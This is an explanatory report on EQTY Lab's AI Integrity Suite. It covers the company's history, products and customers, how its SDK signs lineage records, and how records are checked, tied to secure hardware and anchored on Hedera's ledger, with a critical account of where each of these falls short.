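# EQTY Lab's AI Integrity Suite and its certificates for AI systems

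## What EQTY Lab sells, and to whom

EQTY Lab sells software that helps organisations record how they built and used an AI system, in a form that outsiders can check. Its main product, the AI Integrity Suite, keeps signed records of datasets, models and the computations that link them, and tests those records against rules. It then produces a certificate, which is a shareable summary of the system's recorded history and rule checks. The company aims the suite at organisations that must answer to regulators or the public.

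The product is meant to address a lack of evidence about how AI models are made. Suppose a developer sells a hospital a diagnostic model and tells the hospital's auditor that it trained the model only on scans that patients had agreed to share. The auditor can read the documentation and ask questions, but usually can't trace the model back to its training files, so they have little more than the developer's word.

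Much of that documentation takes the form of a model card, in which the developer describes a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. A card for a skin-cancer classifier might state that the developer trained it on photographs from four clinics and never tested it on children. The developer can publish both statements without an outside check. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), an article about another company in this market, groups model cards with cloud contracts and yearly compliance reports as assertions that vendors make about themselves.

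Regulators are not much better off. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025), Tina Morrison recalled that medical companies still send in their test reports as PDFs, many with screenshots pasted in. Morrison had left the US federal government after 17 years to join EQTY Lab, and so has a product to promote, but the complaint is specific and comes from someone who had to read the files. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out a similar problem for ordinary users, who cannot check that the model the developer names is the one that answered their query. A routing service could have swapped in another model to save money.

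EQTY Lab builds its records from hashes and digital signatures, two long-established cryptographic tools. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Under the common SHA-256 method, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. To make a digital signature, a signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. If a hospital's data manager signs the hash of an approved archive of scans, an auditor can later confirm that the archive is unchanged and that the manager's key was used to sign its hash, but not that the manager was right to approve it.

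### The company since 2022

Jonathan Dotan founded EQTY Lab in 2022, according to *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile by the security vendor NSFOCUS. Before that, he was the founding director of the Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California that applies decentralised networks to human-rights work. NSFOCUS says the company's headquarters are in Los Angeles. ADQ (2024), an Abu Dhabi investment company that works with EQTY Lab, says they are in Switzerland, which would fit the "AG" in the legal name that NSFOCUS gives.

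The NSFOCUS profile makes two small errors in EQTY Lab's favour, which are a reason to treat the profile's customer stories with caution. EQTY Lab has cited "recent studies" for a figure that 91% of organisations had suffered attacks on their software supply chains, but the profile attributes the figure to EQTY Lab's own research. The profile also presents a forecast for the whole confidential-computing market as a forecast for a market that EQTY Lab's product drives.

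On 18 January 2024, during the World Economic Forum at Davos, EQTY Lab, Erasmus.AI and AppTek released ClimateGPT, a set of language models for climate questions. They put it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to AppTek's *Announcing ClimateGPT, the First Open Source Foundational AI Platform* (2024), the release included a research paper and a "lineage explorer". Hedera's *EQTY Lab Brings Open Source AI Integrity Framework to Hugging Face Community* (2024) already described the AI Integrity Suite as EQTY Lab's flagship product. Hedera is a regular partner of EQTY Lab and runs the public ledger it uses to timestamp records.

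On 18 December 2024, EQTY Lab (2024) announced Verifiable Compute, which runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips, and reported deliveries to "first clients" that same month. Accounts of the timing differ. Morrison dated the company's emergence from "stealth mode" to that December, eleven months after Davos. In November 2025, Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) reported at the start that EQTY Lab had launched Verifiable Compute, but at the end described the launch as still to come in 2026. Early deliveries to a few clients, with general sale planned for later, could explain both statements, but that is a guess.

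In July 2025 EQTY Lab (2025) reported that Verifiable Compute was running on Blackwell, a newer generation of NVIDIA chips. In March 2026 EQTY Lab (2026) announced Verifiable Runtime, a product for controlling AI agents. By then the company had also released some of its code as open source. Ecosyste.ms' *eqtylab/integrity*, an entry in an index of open-source software, dates the code library for hashing and signing to 22 January 2026 and lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets others use and change the code freely. Two months later the library had no stars (developers' bookmarks) and one fork (a copy), a sign of slight outside interest, which is often the case for a library so new.

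### What a user does with each part

Verdantix, an analyst firm, describes the suite as combining policy enforcement, lineage tracking, agent governance and secure hardware. Different people would use each of these.

A compliance officer would start in Governance Studio, which NSFOCUS describes as a no-code interface for writing policies that software can test. A bank could, for example, require a completed bias test before any credit model goes into use. On its home page in March 2026, EQTY Lab offered to enforce policies and collect evidence for more than ten compliance frameworks, and to let customers set their own rules.

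An auditor would more likely open Lineage Explorer. Lineage is the recorded chain from source data through each computation to a model or output, and the tool draws that chain as an interactive map. Morrison demonstrated it on MindEye 2, a research model that uses brain scans to reconstruct what people were looking at. Morrison used the map to show what data had gone into the model, which benchmark results EQTY Lab had verified, and that the computations had run on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. The file behind the map contained neither the model nor the data. NSFOCUS says the tool solves AI's "black box" problem by showing a model's inner workings. Nothing in Morrison's demonstration supports that, because a record of which files produced a model does not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

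Attribution Ledger is for people who contribute to AI systems. NSFOCUS describes it as a blockchain record of who contributed data, development work or maintenance, which a company can use to divide payments among them. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train an image model could, in principle, look up that use and claim a share.

AI Guardian covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by searching files or sending commands to other software. It is for whoever is responsible for what the agents do. Hedera (2025) describes a system that connects AI Guardian to a gateway from the consultancy Accenture, through which several agents work together. The system logs the agents' actions and decisions so that a supervisor can review what each one did.

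With this software alone, the owner of a machine could run one program and record another. The company's Verifiable Compute product is meant to prevent this. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the rest of the machine. If a hospital processed patient scans in a TEE on a rented cloud server, the cloud company's administrators could not read the scans from memory. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of the code and settings that the TEE loaded. The hospital compares this report with the software version it approved, and sends the scans only if the two match.

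An operator using Verifiable Compute trains a model, or queries a finished one, on suitable chips. In its 2024 release, EQTY Lab promised a certificate at the end that others can check in a browser, and an automatic halt if the system fails a mandatory rule. Verifiable Runtime extends the idea to agents by moving the checks to a separate NVIDIA processor, which the company says the agents cannot reach. In March 2026 the company announced a "launch" of Verifiable Runtime, but it demonstrated a first step and gave a roadmap for the rest, so it is unclear how much of the product a customer could buy at that point.

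### Which names are current

EQTY Lab's product names have changed over the years, but its recent pages show most of the current ones. The *eqty_sdk Documentation*, the manual for the company's Python software kit, lists Governance Studio as a service that the kit connects to. EQTY Lab's Hugging Face page had Lineage Explorer running in November 2026, next to an older "legacy" version. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the company offers tools for customers who want to run an "EQTY Lab Governance Platform" on their own servers.

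| Name | What it refers to | Where the name appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI Integrity Suite | The product range as a whole | EQTY Lab, release of March 2026 |
| Governance Studio | Writing and testing rules | EQTY Lab, current software manual |
| Lineage Explorer | Map of a system's recorded history | EQTY Lab, Hugging Face page, November 2026 |
| AI Guardian | Oversight of agents | EQTY Lab, home page, copy of March 2026 |
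| Verifiable Compute | Records made inside secure hardware | EQTY Lab, release of March 2026 |
| Verifiable Runtime | Control of agents from separate hardware | EQTY Lab, release of March 2026 |
| AI Gateway | First software built on Verifiable Runtime | EQTY Lab, release of March 2026 |
| Governance Platform | Package for a customer's own servers | EQTY Lab, GitHub page, copy of September 2026 |
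| Attribution Ledger | Credit and payment for contributors | NSFOCUS; the company's home page has "AI Attribution" |

An undated release that Content Engine reposted uses the name "AI Guardian" in its company description, where other releases use "AI Integrity Suite". This could mislead readers into thinking the suite was renamed. The March 2026 release uses "AI Integrity Suite" in that description, so AI Guardian is probably one part of the range rather than a new name for all of it.

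The company has never settled on one name for its certificates either. The home page uses "AI Certificates", while the December 2024 release uses "certificates of authenticity and compliance" near the top and "AI audit and lineage certificate" further down. These seem to be different names for the same kind of document, and the word "certificate" covers them all.

### The customers

EQTY Lab ends its releases with a line about the sectors it serves. Throughout 2024 the line named the public sector, life sciences and media. By July 2025 finance had replaced media, and the March 2026 release has the same wording. The change may mean little, since the December 2024 announcement mentioned all four sectors elsewhere. But it suggests that paying artists for their data, once a prominent use, is now less important to the company than serving banks.

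ADQ, a sovereign investor with assets of $225 billion in mid-2024, is the best documented of the named customers. In October 2024 it announced a partnership under which its teams "will deploy" the AI Integrity Suite, so the evidence is the customer's own report of an agreement and a plan. ADQ wrote that the suite "ensures" that its models are reliable and secure. The Abu Dhabi government's press office, Abu Dhabi Media Office, used the more careful "aims to ensure" in its nearly identical text, *ADQ partners with EQTY Lab to accelerate AI adoption across its portfolio*.

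ADQ described ClimateGPT, a climate model, as already in use at two of its portfolio companies in 2024. Masdar, a renewable-energy company, had EQTY Lab set up the model to search its technology journals and help draft new articles. ADNEC Group had used it to build a library of research. ADQ did not describe the AI Integrity Suite itself as already in use.

The best evidence that anyone has deployed one of EQTY Lab's own products comes from SCAN, a British cloud provider. In the July 2025 release, its chief executive, Elan Raja, called SCAN the first infrastructure provider to deploy Verifiable Compute on Blackwell chips. SCAN had also lent EQTY Lab the chips for its development work, so it is a supplier as well as a customer. Raja described what SCAN's clients "can now" do but did not name any who were doing it.

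Accenture is at an earlier stage. EQTY Lab wrote in the same release that Accenture's Brussels laboratory for the public sector "will be testing and deploying" Verifiable Compute. By November 2025, Hedera had reported a demonstration at an NVIDIA conference in Washington. It included a tabletop exercise to train government staff to handle emergencies and cyberattacks with the help of agents, and to supervise those agents. Accenture was still drawing up playbooks and pricing models. This is a pilot at most, and Hedera, which has an interest in governments using its ledger, named no government that had signed up.

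According to NSFOCUS, EQTY Lab's work for Hala Systems, a technology company that works in conflict zones, involved "verifiable AI agents" that supported European prosecutors in cases about Ukraine. If true, that would be the most consequential use of the technology so far, since a court might one day test the records. NSFOCUS gives no date, case or prosecutor's office. Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz* lists joint work by Starling Lab and Hala Systems on evidence from Ukraine, including a March 2023 briefing for a US ambassador, Beth Van Schaack, on the work's place in international criminal law. Given Dotan's history at Starling Lab, EQTY Lab may well have continued that work. NSFOCUS may also have confused EQTY Lab with Starling Lab.

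The evidence on Living Content is similar. NSFOCUS calls it a creative platform that has adopted Attribution Ledger so that artists can see how AI training used their work and receive payment. That would be a working deployment, but NSFOCUS doesn't say how many artists are involved or how much they have been paid. NSFOCUS also mentions a project with Princeton University on brain data. This is probably MindEye 2, a research demonstration presented by Morrison, who works for EQTY Lab.

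### Funding, prices and news of 2026

Outside sources document one likely investment in EQTY Lab. Forrester's *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025) records the company as one of ten finalists in the 2025 Innovation Sandbox, a contest for young security companies. RSAC, the organiser, states in *Innovation Sandbox* that each finalist from 2025 onwards would receive $5 million through a SAFE, a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. The money comes from Crosspoint Capital Partners, which owns the conference. EQTY Lab probably accepted the investment, but Forrester could not establish whether a finalist may decline it and still compete.

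EQTY Lab publishes no prices, according to *Orynq vs EQTY Lab* (2026), a comparison page by its competitor Flux Point Studios. ADQ's announcement doesn't give a contract value either.

There has been little public news about EQTY Lab's customers in 2026. The March release, which appears to be the company's latest announcement, quotes an NVIDIA engineer but names no buyer. Later public activity has been technical. In November 2026, the company's Hugging Face page showed that staff had updated a small language model within the previous month. The model is named after Banking77, a public collection of questions from bank customers.

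## Recording datasets, models, runs and agents, and checking the record

Developers make these records by calling eqty_sdk, EQTY Lab's Python software kit, from their own programs. The kit does the hashing and signing and saves the results as statements, which are single machine-readable claims, such as that a computation took a certain file as input. According to *Service*, a page of the kit's manual, developers need a remote service only to share their records with other systems and can do everything else on one computer.

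### Making a record

The manual's introductory example, EQTY Lab's *Basic Workflow*, is a short program that joins a system prompt (standing instructions for a language model), a user's request and a number into one text. It doesn't call a model.

The program starts with `init()`, which creates a working folder on the developer's disk and a default context. The record is still empty at this point. EQTY Lab's *Context* defines a context as a container for related statements. The context also determines what goes into the manifest, the file the developer exports at the end. A bank that keeps its credit and fraud models in separate contexts can give an auditor the records of one without the other.

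Next the program creates a signer, which holds the key for signing statements. The kit attributes every statement to the signer's decentralized identifier (DID), which others can check without a central registry. Here the DID is the prefix "did:key:" followed by the public key. The signer's name in the example, "Basic Workflow Signer", is only a label.

The program then registers its first input, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The kit hashes the sentence and turns the hash into a content identifier (CID), a name that changes if the data changes. According to EQTY Lab's *Assets*, each registration produces three statements. One registers the data under its CID, another holds the description the developer typed, and the third holds a signed credential.

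Developers can register 21 types of asset, including datasets, models, prompts, tools and agents. The developer chooses the type, and the kit does not check whether it fits. The example registers its system prompt as a dataset, although the kit has a type for system prompts. Developers can also add their own fields, such as an owner or a version number.

The strength of a record depends more on what the hash covers than on the label. In EQTY Lab's *Nested Contexts*, a longer example, the program registers a "model" called Meeting Summarizer that consists of three short texts giving a name, a provider and a version. The hash covers those texts but none of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so someone could replace the weights without changing the CID. Registering the folder of weights gives a much stronger record. Similarly, a hash of an agent's name is of little use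 compared with a hash of its actual instructions, tools and settings.

The developer marks a function by writing `@compute` above it. When the program runs the function, the kit records a computation with its declared inputs and its output. In the example, the inputs are the system prompt, the request "Summarize the last meeting in three bullets." and a "temperature" of 0.2. Temperature usually controls how random a model's answers are, but here the function only pastes the number into the text. An auditor who saw it in the record might wrongly assume that a model had run at that setting.

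Developers can record an agent's actions in the same way. If a bank marked the function its agent uses to issue refunds, every refund would create a computation record that links the customer's request to the result.

Finally, the program exports the manifest as basic-workflow.json. According to EQTY Lab's *Compute*, the kit assembles the manifest by starting from the computations and following their links to the other statements. The manifest can also include the data itself. EQTY Lab's *Init And Config* describes a setting that keeps a copy of everything the kit hashes. With it on, an auditor wouldn't need to ask for the files, but a hospital would probably leave the setting off for patient scans.

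### Choosing a signer

EQTY Lab's *Signer* covers keys that the kit creates or imports, a remote signing service and the company's notary. The company's open-source integrity library, written in Rust, has more options. Its Ecosyste.ms entry lists signers for YubiKey and YubiHSM, two devices that hold keys, and one called "akv", which probably stands for Microsoft's Azure Key Vault.

A software key on the developer's own machine is the easiest to use. It is free and works offline, so it suits tests and early research. But anyone who copies the key can produce signatures that look exactly like the developer's.

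A device such as a YubiKey makes that kind of theft harder because the private key stays inside it. Malicious software on the computer could still use the device to sign false records while it is plugged in. A cloud vault has a similar advantage and suits teams because an administrator can decide which programs may use the key, but the team then depends on the cloud company and a network connection.

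With a remote signing service, an organisation can keep its signing keys in one place, away from developers' laptops. The kit connects to the service with an API key, a password for programs. If a developer leaves, the organisation can cancel the API key without replacing the signing key. But if a whole department shares one signing key, an auditor can't tell from the signature who in the department made a record.

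These signers protect keys, but none checks whether a statement is true. The notary is meant to help with this by signing from inside secure hardware. EQTY Lab presents it as a way to record the data and code a computation actually used.

### Checking a record in the browser

Anyone who receives a manifest can check its statements with *@eqtylab/integrity-js*, an EQTY Lab program that runs in a web browser. Lineage Explorer, the company's map of a system's history, uses the same program. The check runs on the recipient's own computer, so the recipient has to trust the program but doesn't have to rely on an answer from EQTY Lab's servers. A package index showed the program at version 0.0.2 with 283 downloads, so probably few outsiders have examined it.

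The check has two parts. The first tests the statement:

1. The program reads the statement and takes out its embedded identifier. A hash can't cover a text that contains that same hash.
2. It puts the rest into a standard form called RDFC 1.0. Two programs might save the same statement with its fields in a different order, which would give two different hashes. The standard form removes such differences.
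3. It computes a CID from the result with BLAKE3, a fast hash method.
4. It compares this CID with the embedded one. If they match, the statement passes.

The second part tests the credential, which follows a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0* (Longley and Sporny, 2024) sets out the W3C's draft rules for protecting credentials with cryptographic proofs. EQTY Lab's program checks that the credential names the statement in question, then checks the signature against the public key in the DID.

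Both parts are necessary. Suppose a record lists a set of licensed photographs as training data, and someone edits it to list a different set. If they leave the old identifier in place, the first part fails. If they compute a new identifier, which anyone can do, the credential still refers to the old statement and the second part fails. To pass both, they would have to write a new credential and sign it with their own key. Only the different DID would then reveal the change.

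A pass therefore means that the statement has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key. To learn who holds that key, the auditor needs another source, such as a list of DIDs that the developer's organisation has published. The auditor must also hash the file they received and compare the result with the CID in the statement, because the file may not be the one the statement describes.

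Statements use terms such as "input" that are defined in separate files, so a later edit to those files could also change what an old statement means. According to the integrity library's GitHub page, EQTY Lab names its own vocabulary files by CID and builds copies of them into the program, so nobody can quietly redefine a term.

### A benchmark result from ClimateGPT

When ClimateGPT came out in January 2024, EQTY Lab's head of research, Ariana Fowler, told Hedera that the data and computing behind it would remain "accountable and verifiable". The model's files on Hugging Face contain real records from late 2023. One is for its result on Winogrande, a benchmark in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words. Tyler's *update integrity files*, a change to the project's records, gives the full entry.

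| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CID beginning bafkr4ia22qp2 | Hash of the results folder |
| Registration | CID beginning baga6yaq6ebbo | Hash of the statement that registered the folder |
| Registered by | DID beginning zDnaey3UCSX | The signer's public key |
| Timestamp | 30 November 2023, 22:09:19 UTC | Probably the clock of the computer that made the record |
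| Name | "winogrande: llama2-7b-erasmus-c2 benchmark result" | Someone's description |
| Source | A folder on GitHub | Someone's description |
| Licence | "Custom License - Refer to the official site for terms" | Someone's description |
| Catalogue date | 5 January 2024 | The catalogue, five weeks after the test |

Only the two CIDs depend on the content of the data. The descriptions came later, and a script probably filled them in, since neighbouring entries have catalogue dates only seconds apart. Such descriptions may contain little information. The licence field, for example, refers readers to an official site, but the field for a link to that site is empty.

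Tyler rewrote this entry and dozens of others, but the CIDs in their file names stayed the same because each CID belongs to the results folder and does not cover the description. This isn't a fault, but it means someone could change the licence or the model's name without changing the CID. A reader would have to check the edit history on Hugging Face to notice.

The entry doesn't include the score, so a reader has to open the results folder to find it. The entry describes the folder as an "iroh-collection", a format that lists the hash of each file and then hashes the list. If someone edited a file to raise the model's score, the file's hash would change, which would change the list and so the CID of the whole folder. A reader who hashed the folder would see that it no longer matched the record.

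The record would still pass its check because nobody had altered it, so a reader who checked only the record would miss the false score.

The person who raised the score could also register the altered folder as a new result, under a new key. This would be hard to spot in ClimateGPT's case, because Tyler's update contains twelve benchmark results with twelve different DIDs, and another unfamiliar one would not stand out. Perhaps the DIDs differ because each test ran in a fresh environment that made its own key. A reader needs a trustworthy list of the project's keys to learn much from the signatures.

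Today's browser check may not work on these older records. The Winogrande entry refers to its registration in another standard form, JCS. Affinidi, a maker of digital-identity software, supports both forms and explains that JCS standardizes a file's text, while RDFC first converts its content into linked facts. The same statement can therefore have a different hash under each method, so a reader would have to use JCS to check the older records.

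The files also contain ordinary mistakes. In the record of a benchmark run on 9 December 2023, the identifier for the computation ends with a stray comma. CIDs don't contain commas, so a program that looked for that exact identifier would find nothing. Another entry, named "LlaMa2-Chat-7B", links to Llama-2-7b-hf, which is Meta's base model, not the version it tuned for conversation. Hashing can't catch this kind of error, so a reader would have to follow the link, or compare the CID with that of each model, to find out which one the team had used.

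### How a record can go wrong

The most basic problem is that a developer can record a computation that never happened. The second program in EQTY Lab's *Nested Contexts* records one called "Summarize Meeting", with a model and a prompt as inputs and a three-line summary as output. No model runs, because the programmer wrote the summary into the script. The resulting statements should still pass the browser check. Developers have good reasons to declare computations by hand, such as when the work was done in a system that can't run the kit. But an auditor can't tell from the signature whether the work took place. Rerunning the model would help only a little, since language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

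Developers can also forget to mark a step. Suppose a team collects medical notes, runs a program that deletes the difficult cases, and trains a model on the rest. If nobody marked the deletion program with `@compute`, the record would begin with the shortened dataset. It would look complete to auditors unless they already knew about the original notes. The best way to notice the gap would be to check evidence from outside the record, such as storage logs or the number of patients in the original study.

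A similar gap can appear inside a marked step, because the kit records only the inputs the developer declares. A function might take a list of loan applications as its declared input and also read a list of blocked postcodes from disk. The record would include the applications but not the postcodes. In this case, rerunning the function could expose the gap, since it would fail or give different results without the second list.

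Another problem is that the kit can leave out hidden files, links to files stored elsewhere and anything listed in .gitignore when it hashes a folder. EQTY Lab's example leaves out all three. The .gitignore file tells the version-control program Git what to skip, and teams often list their largest data files there, so a folder's CID might cover the code but none of the training data. Someone could then replace the data without changing the CID.

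An auditor can test whether the record includes a data file by altering a copy of the file and hashing the folder again. If the CID stays the same, the file was not part of the record. The auditor has to use the developer's settings, since different settings can give a different CID for an unchanged folder.

Many companies process large datasets with Spark, which loads tables into memory across several machines. EQTY Lab's *Spark Parquet Input* explains that the in-memory table has no stable form to hash, and recommends recording the file that the table came from. That is sensible as long as the table still matches the file. But if a developer loaded a table of a million customers, removed everyone under 25 and passed the rest to a marked function, the record would still name the full file. The function in EQTY Lab's example counts rows, so an auditor could count the rows in the file and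 see the difference. If the function trained a model instead, the auditor would have no such easy check and would need to read the code.

Finally, a developer may believe that a model has its own signature when it doesn't. Besides its usual credential, the kit can produce a separate signature for a model, in a format from the open-source project Sigstore. According to EQTY Lab's *Model Signing*, the developer must switch the feature on and register the model from a folder on disk, and the signer must use a SECP256R1 key. If the key is of the wrong type, the kit logs a warning, but the program finishes normally and the model appears in the manifest without the extra signature. A team could easily miss the warning in a busy server's logs. It would be safer to have the release process check for the signature and stop if it is missing.

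## Tying the record to secure hardware and a public ledger

A signing key protects a record from outsiders, but not from the person who controls the computer. For example, a hospital's contractor could train a diagnostic model on scans that patients never agreed to share. If the contractor then manually entered the approved archive as the input, every signature would still be valid.

Verifiable Compute moves the work and the signing into a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the contractor would have to defeat the chip's protections to do this.

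### From the processor to the notary

The process starts with a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, and cloud companies run many of them on each server. Normally the server's owner can read their memory. EQTY Lab uses Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the server's operating system from accessing it. The hospital's scans and the training program would go inside this virtual machine.

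Most of the training happens on a graphics processor (GPU), so the protection has to cover that chip too. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 have their own TEEs. Software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine, and the two chips then exchange data in encrypted form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, rates NVIDIA's system the most relevant to AI governance because the TEE is on the AI chip itself. It also concludes that attestation on such chips needs more research before governments could rely on it.

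An attestation is the hardware's signed report of what it loaded. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out how one works. As the TEE loads a program, it computes a hash of the program, known as a measurement. When the program finishes, it asks the hardware to sign a report that contains this measurement and a hash of the input and output. The recipient then checks three things:

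- The signature leads back to a key that the chip maker or cloud company has published.
- The measurement equals the one the recipient expects for that program.
- The other hash matches the input and output that the recipient has.

If the contractor had altered the training program, the measurements would differ, but the auditor has to know which measurement to expect. Jin and colleagues used an open-source program, so anyone could compute the expected measurement. EQTY Lab doesn't explain in its 2024 release or its software manual where an auditor would get this measurement for Verifiable Compute.

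The Intel and NVIDIA chips also produce separate attestations, and an auditor needs to know that both belong to the same job. In a post on the day EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute, Hedera (2024) wrote only that attestations can be "composed" to describe a whole series of computations.

Intel's Tiber Trust Authority service checks attestations on the recipient's behalf. In *Verifiable Compute*, Anand Pashupathy, the Intel vice president responsible for confidential computing, wrote that EQTY Lab's framework "can integrate" with the service, which suggests that customers have to opt in. He calls this independent attestation, but it is independent only of the cloud company, not of Intel, which made the processor.

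The notary signs next. It probably exists to sign the many statements about particular datasets and models that a lineage record needs, since a hardware attestation covers only a program and perhaps one or two hashes. According to EQTY Lab's manual, the developer creates a notary signer, optionally giving the web address of a notary service, and the kit then uses this signer like any other.

The biggest gap in the public description is that it doesn't explain how the notary gets its information about the computation. The manual is compatible with two designs. If the notary observes the computation from inside the same TEE, its signature is strong evidence of what happened. If it only receives finished statements over a network, the contractor could send it a false one from an ordinary laptop, and the signature would show only that the notary had received the statement.

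The manual also doesn't explain how an auditor could tell that the notary's key is inside secure hardware. A common solution is to include a hash of the notary's public key in an attestation, so that the chip's signature covers the key. The 2024 release offers a white paper on the product's website. It is worth requesting, since neither Hedera nor Intel quotes it or supplies the missing details.

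Customers also can't assume that every EQTY Lab record is tied to secure hardware. The company's open-source library includes software keys by default and offers the notary as an optional extra (EQTY Lab, 2026).

### What the ledger adds

EQTY Lab's tools compile the attestations for a piece of work into an exported file called a manifest. They anchor the manifest on Hedera's public ledger through the Hedera Consensus Service, which orders and timestamps messages. According to NSFOCUS, the ledger receives only fingerprints of the records, while the data can stay on the customer's systems.

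An auditor who receives the manifest a year later can hash it and compare the result with the hash on the ledger. If the contractor has since removed a dataset from the manifest, the hashes will differ. Without the ledger, the contractor could have signed a new version and thrown the old one away.

The timestamp also helps when someone finds a flaw in the hardware. Suppose researchers announce in June that attackers can forge a certain chip's attestations. A record anchored in March can't have been forged after that announcement, although someone who knew about the flaw by March could have forged it.

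A ledger timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, not when the computation took place. The contractor could make a record on an unrepaired machine in June and anchor it in August. Hedera wrote that timestamps should also let people trust attestations made after a repair, but the timestamp alone isn't enough for that. To know whether the machine had the repair, the auditor would have to check the attestation for the version of the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

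Hedera's network would accept the hash of a false manifest just as it would accept the hash of a true one, so putting a record on the ledger doesn't show that it's true. The contractor could also train the model ten times and hand over only the most favorable record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, treats this as a separate problem, since an inspector needs some way to find out whether a developer has deleted or hidden certificates.

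Hedera says it can handle more than 10,000 transactions per second and describes the service as suitable for recording millions of AI operations in real time. Whether it is suitable depends on how EQTY Lab groups the operations. If a million agents each took one action per second, and each action needed its own message, the load would be about 100 times Hedera's stated capacity. Putting many actions into one manifest and anchoring a single hash would avoid the problem. Hedera's 2024 post describes logging each computation in one passage and anchoring a compiled manifest in another.

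The cost is small either way. In 2025 NSFOCUS put the price at about $0.0001 per message, or $100 for a million, though Hedera may have changed it since. NSFOCUS also wrote that an entry becomes final in three to five seconds. That is fast enough for an audit trail, but an agent that had to wait for the ledger before every action would be considerably slower.

### The claim to meet SLSA Level 3

Hedera's post calls Verifiable Compute a "hardware-based SLSA Security Level 3 system". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for building software securely. At Level 1, the producer provides a record of how it built a program. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs that record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of build scripts, so that a developer can't forge the record by editing a script.

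This is close to what the notary is meant to do, so the claim is a reasonable description of the design. But Hedera doesn't say who assessed the system. Morrison, the former regulator who joined EQTY Lab, said in a 2025 talk that prominent AI companies had been unable to reach Level 3 "until now", and didn't name an assessor either, so the rating may well be EQTY Lab's own.

Even with an outside assessment, the hospital would learn little about its model from the rating. SLSA covers how a producer builds software, not whether patients agreed to share their scans or whether the diagnoses are accurate.

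### The MindEye 2 demonstration and the move to Blackwell

Morrison gave that talk at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and used it to show the record of MindEye 2, the brain-scan model. The talk is the most detailed public demonstration of Verifiable Compute. EQTY Lab had verified the model's benchmark results without rerunning the work. This would be useful to an auditor who has no GPUs, though the auditor would rely on the hardware and the notary instead.

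According to Morrison, ordinary attestation proves that a computation was confidential and shows the environment it ran in, while Verifiable Compute adds proof of "governance, correctness, and computation". "Correctness" is too strong, because if the benchmark program had miscounted the right answers, the record would still contain the wrong score.

The MindEye 2 record placed the work in North Carolina, but attestations don't normally include a location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who see the H100's TEE as a plausible basis for location checks, though these are still only a proposal. The location in the record therefore probably came from the cloud provider or from someone's description.

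Morrison put the computing overhead at 10% but did not say what EQTY Lab had measured. Jin and colleagues found that an agent and its safety checks took 25% to 38% longer inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud, mostly because of encryption and the extra steps needed to reach the network. A long training run that seldom uses the network might slow down less, so 10% is believable.

The Blackwell chips in the July 2025 deployment support TEE-I/O, which protects data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. EQTY Lab called the result a "reference implementation", which usually means a working example for others to copy. SCAN's statement supports the claim that the implementation ran on real hardware, but isn't evidence of how well it performs under a customer's workload.

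Outsiders have tested the hardware, but apparently not EQTY Lab's additions to it. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated TDX virtual machines with H100 GPUs on Google's cloud and reported both strengths and constraints. Verifiable Compute uses the same two technologies, but the evaluation did not cover the notary or the manifests.

### The 400,000-fold speed claim

In the Blackwell release, EQTY Lab claimed performance gains of "over 400,000x" compared with "conventional methods". Hedera later changed the comparison to "conventional cryptographic methods". Neither company named the method or the task. Hedera's page also lists the figure as an improvement "on Blackwell", which a reader could mistake for a gain over the H100.

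The baseline is most likely a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) describes such proofs as a way to verify results without rerunning the work or exposing sensitive data. Morrison probably had them in mind when she called other technology "much more computationally intensive".

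Attestation adds less overhead because the hardware only has to hash the program once, run it at close to normal speed and sign a short report at the end. The hardware signs the same kind of report whether the computation takes a second or a month.

A zero-knowledge proof has to cover all the arithmetic in a calculation, so the prover turns the calculation into equations and proves that all of them hold. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026, does this for the replies of language models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The model uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so the proof has to cover billions of multiplications per token.

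| | Hardware attestation (Jin and colleagues) | Zero-knowledge proof (Pogorelec) |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 25–38% more time | About 72 times ordinary use per GPU, or 94 at the heaviest load |
| Producing the evidence | About 0.1 seconds per reply | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Checking the evidence | About 0.005 seconds | About 17 seconds for a 1,024-token request |
| Whom or what to trust | The chip maker or cloud company | The mathematics and the checking software |

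The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the agent that Jin and colleagues tested called language models on outside services, but they give a sense of how large the speed advantage might be today. If Verifiable Compute adds 10% to the time a run takes, a 400,000-fold advantage would require a baseline that takes about 440,000 times as long as the run itself. Against FlashProve, the advantage would be only 65 to 85 times.

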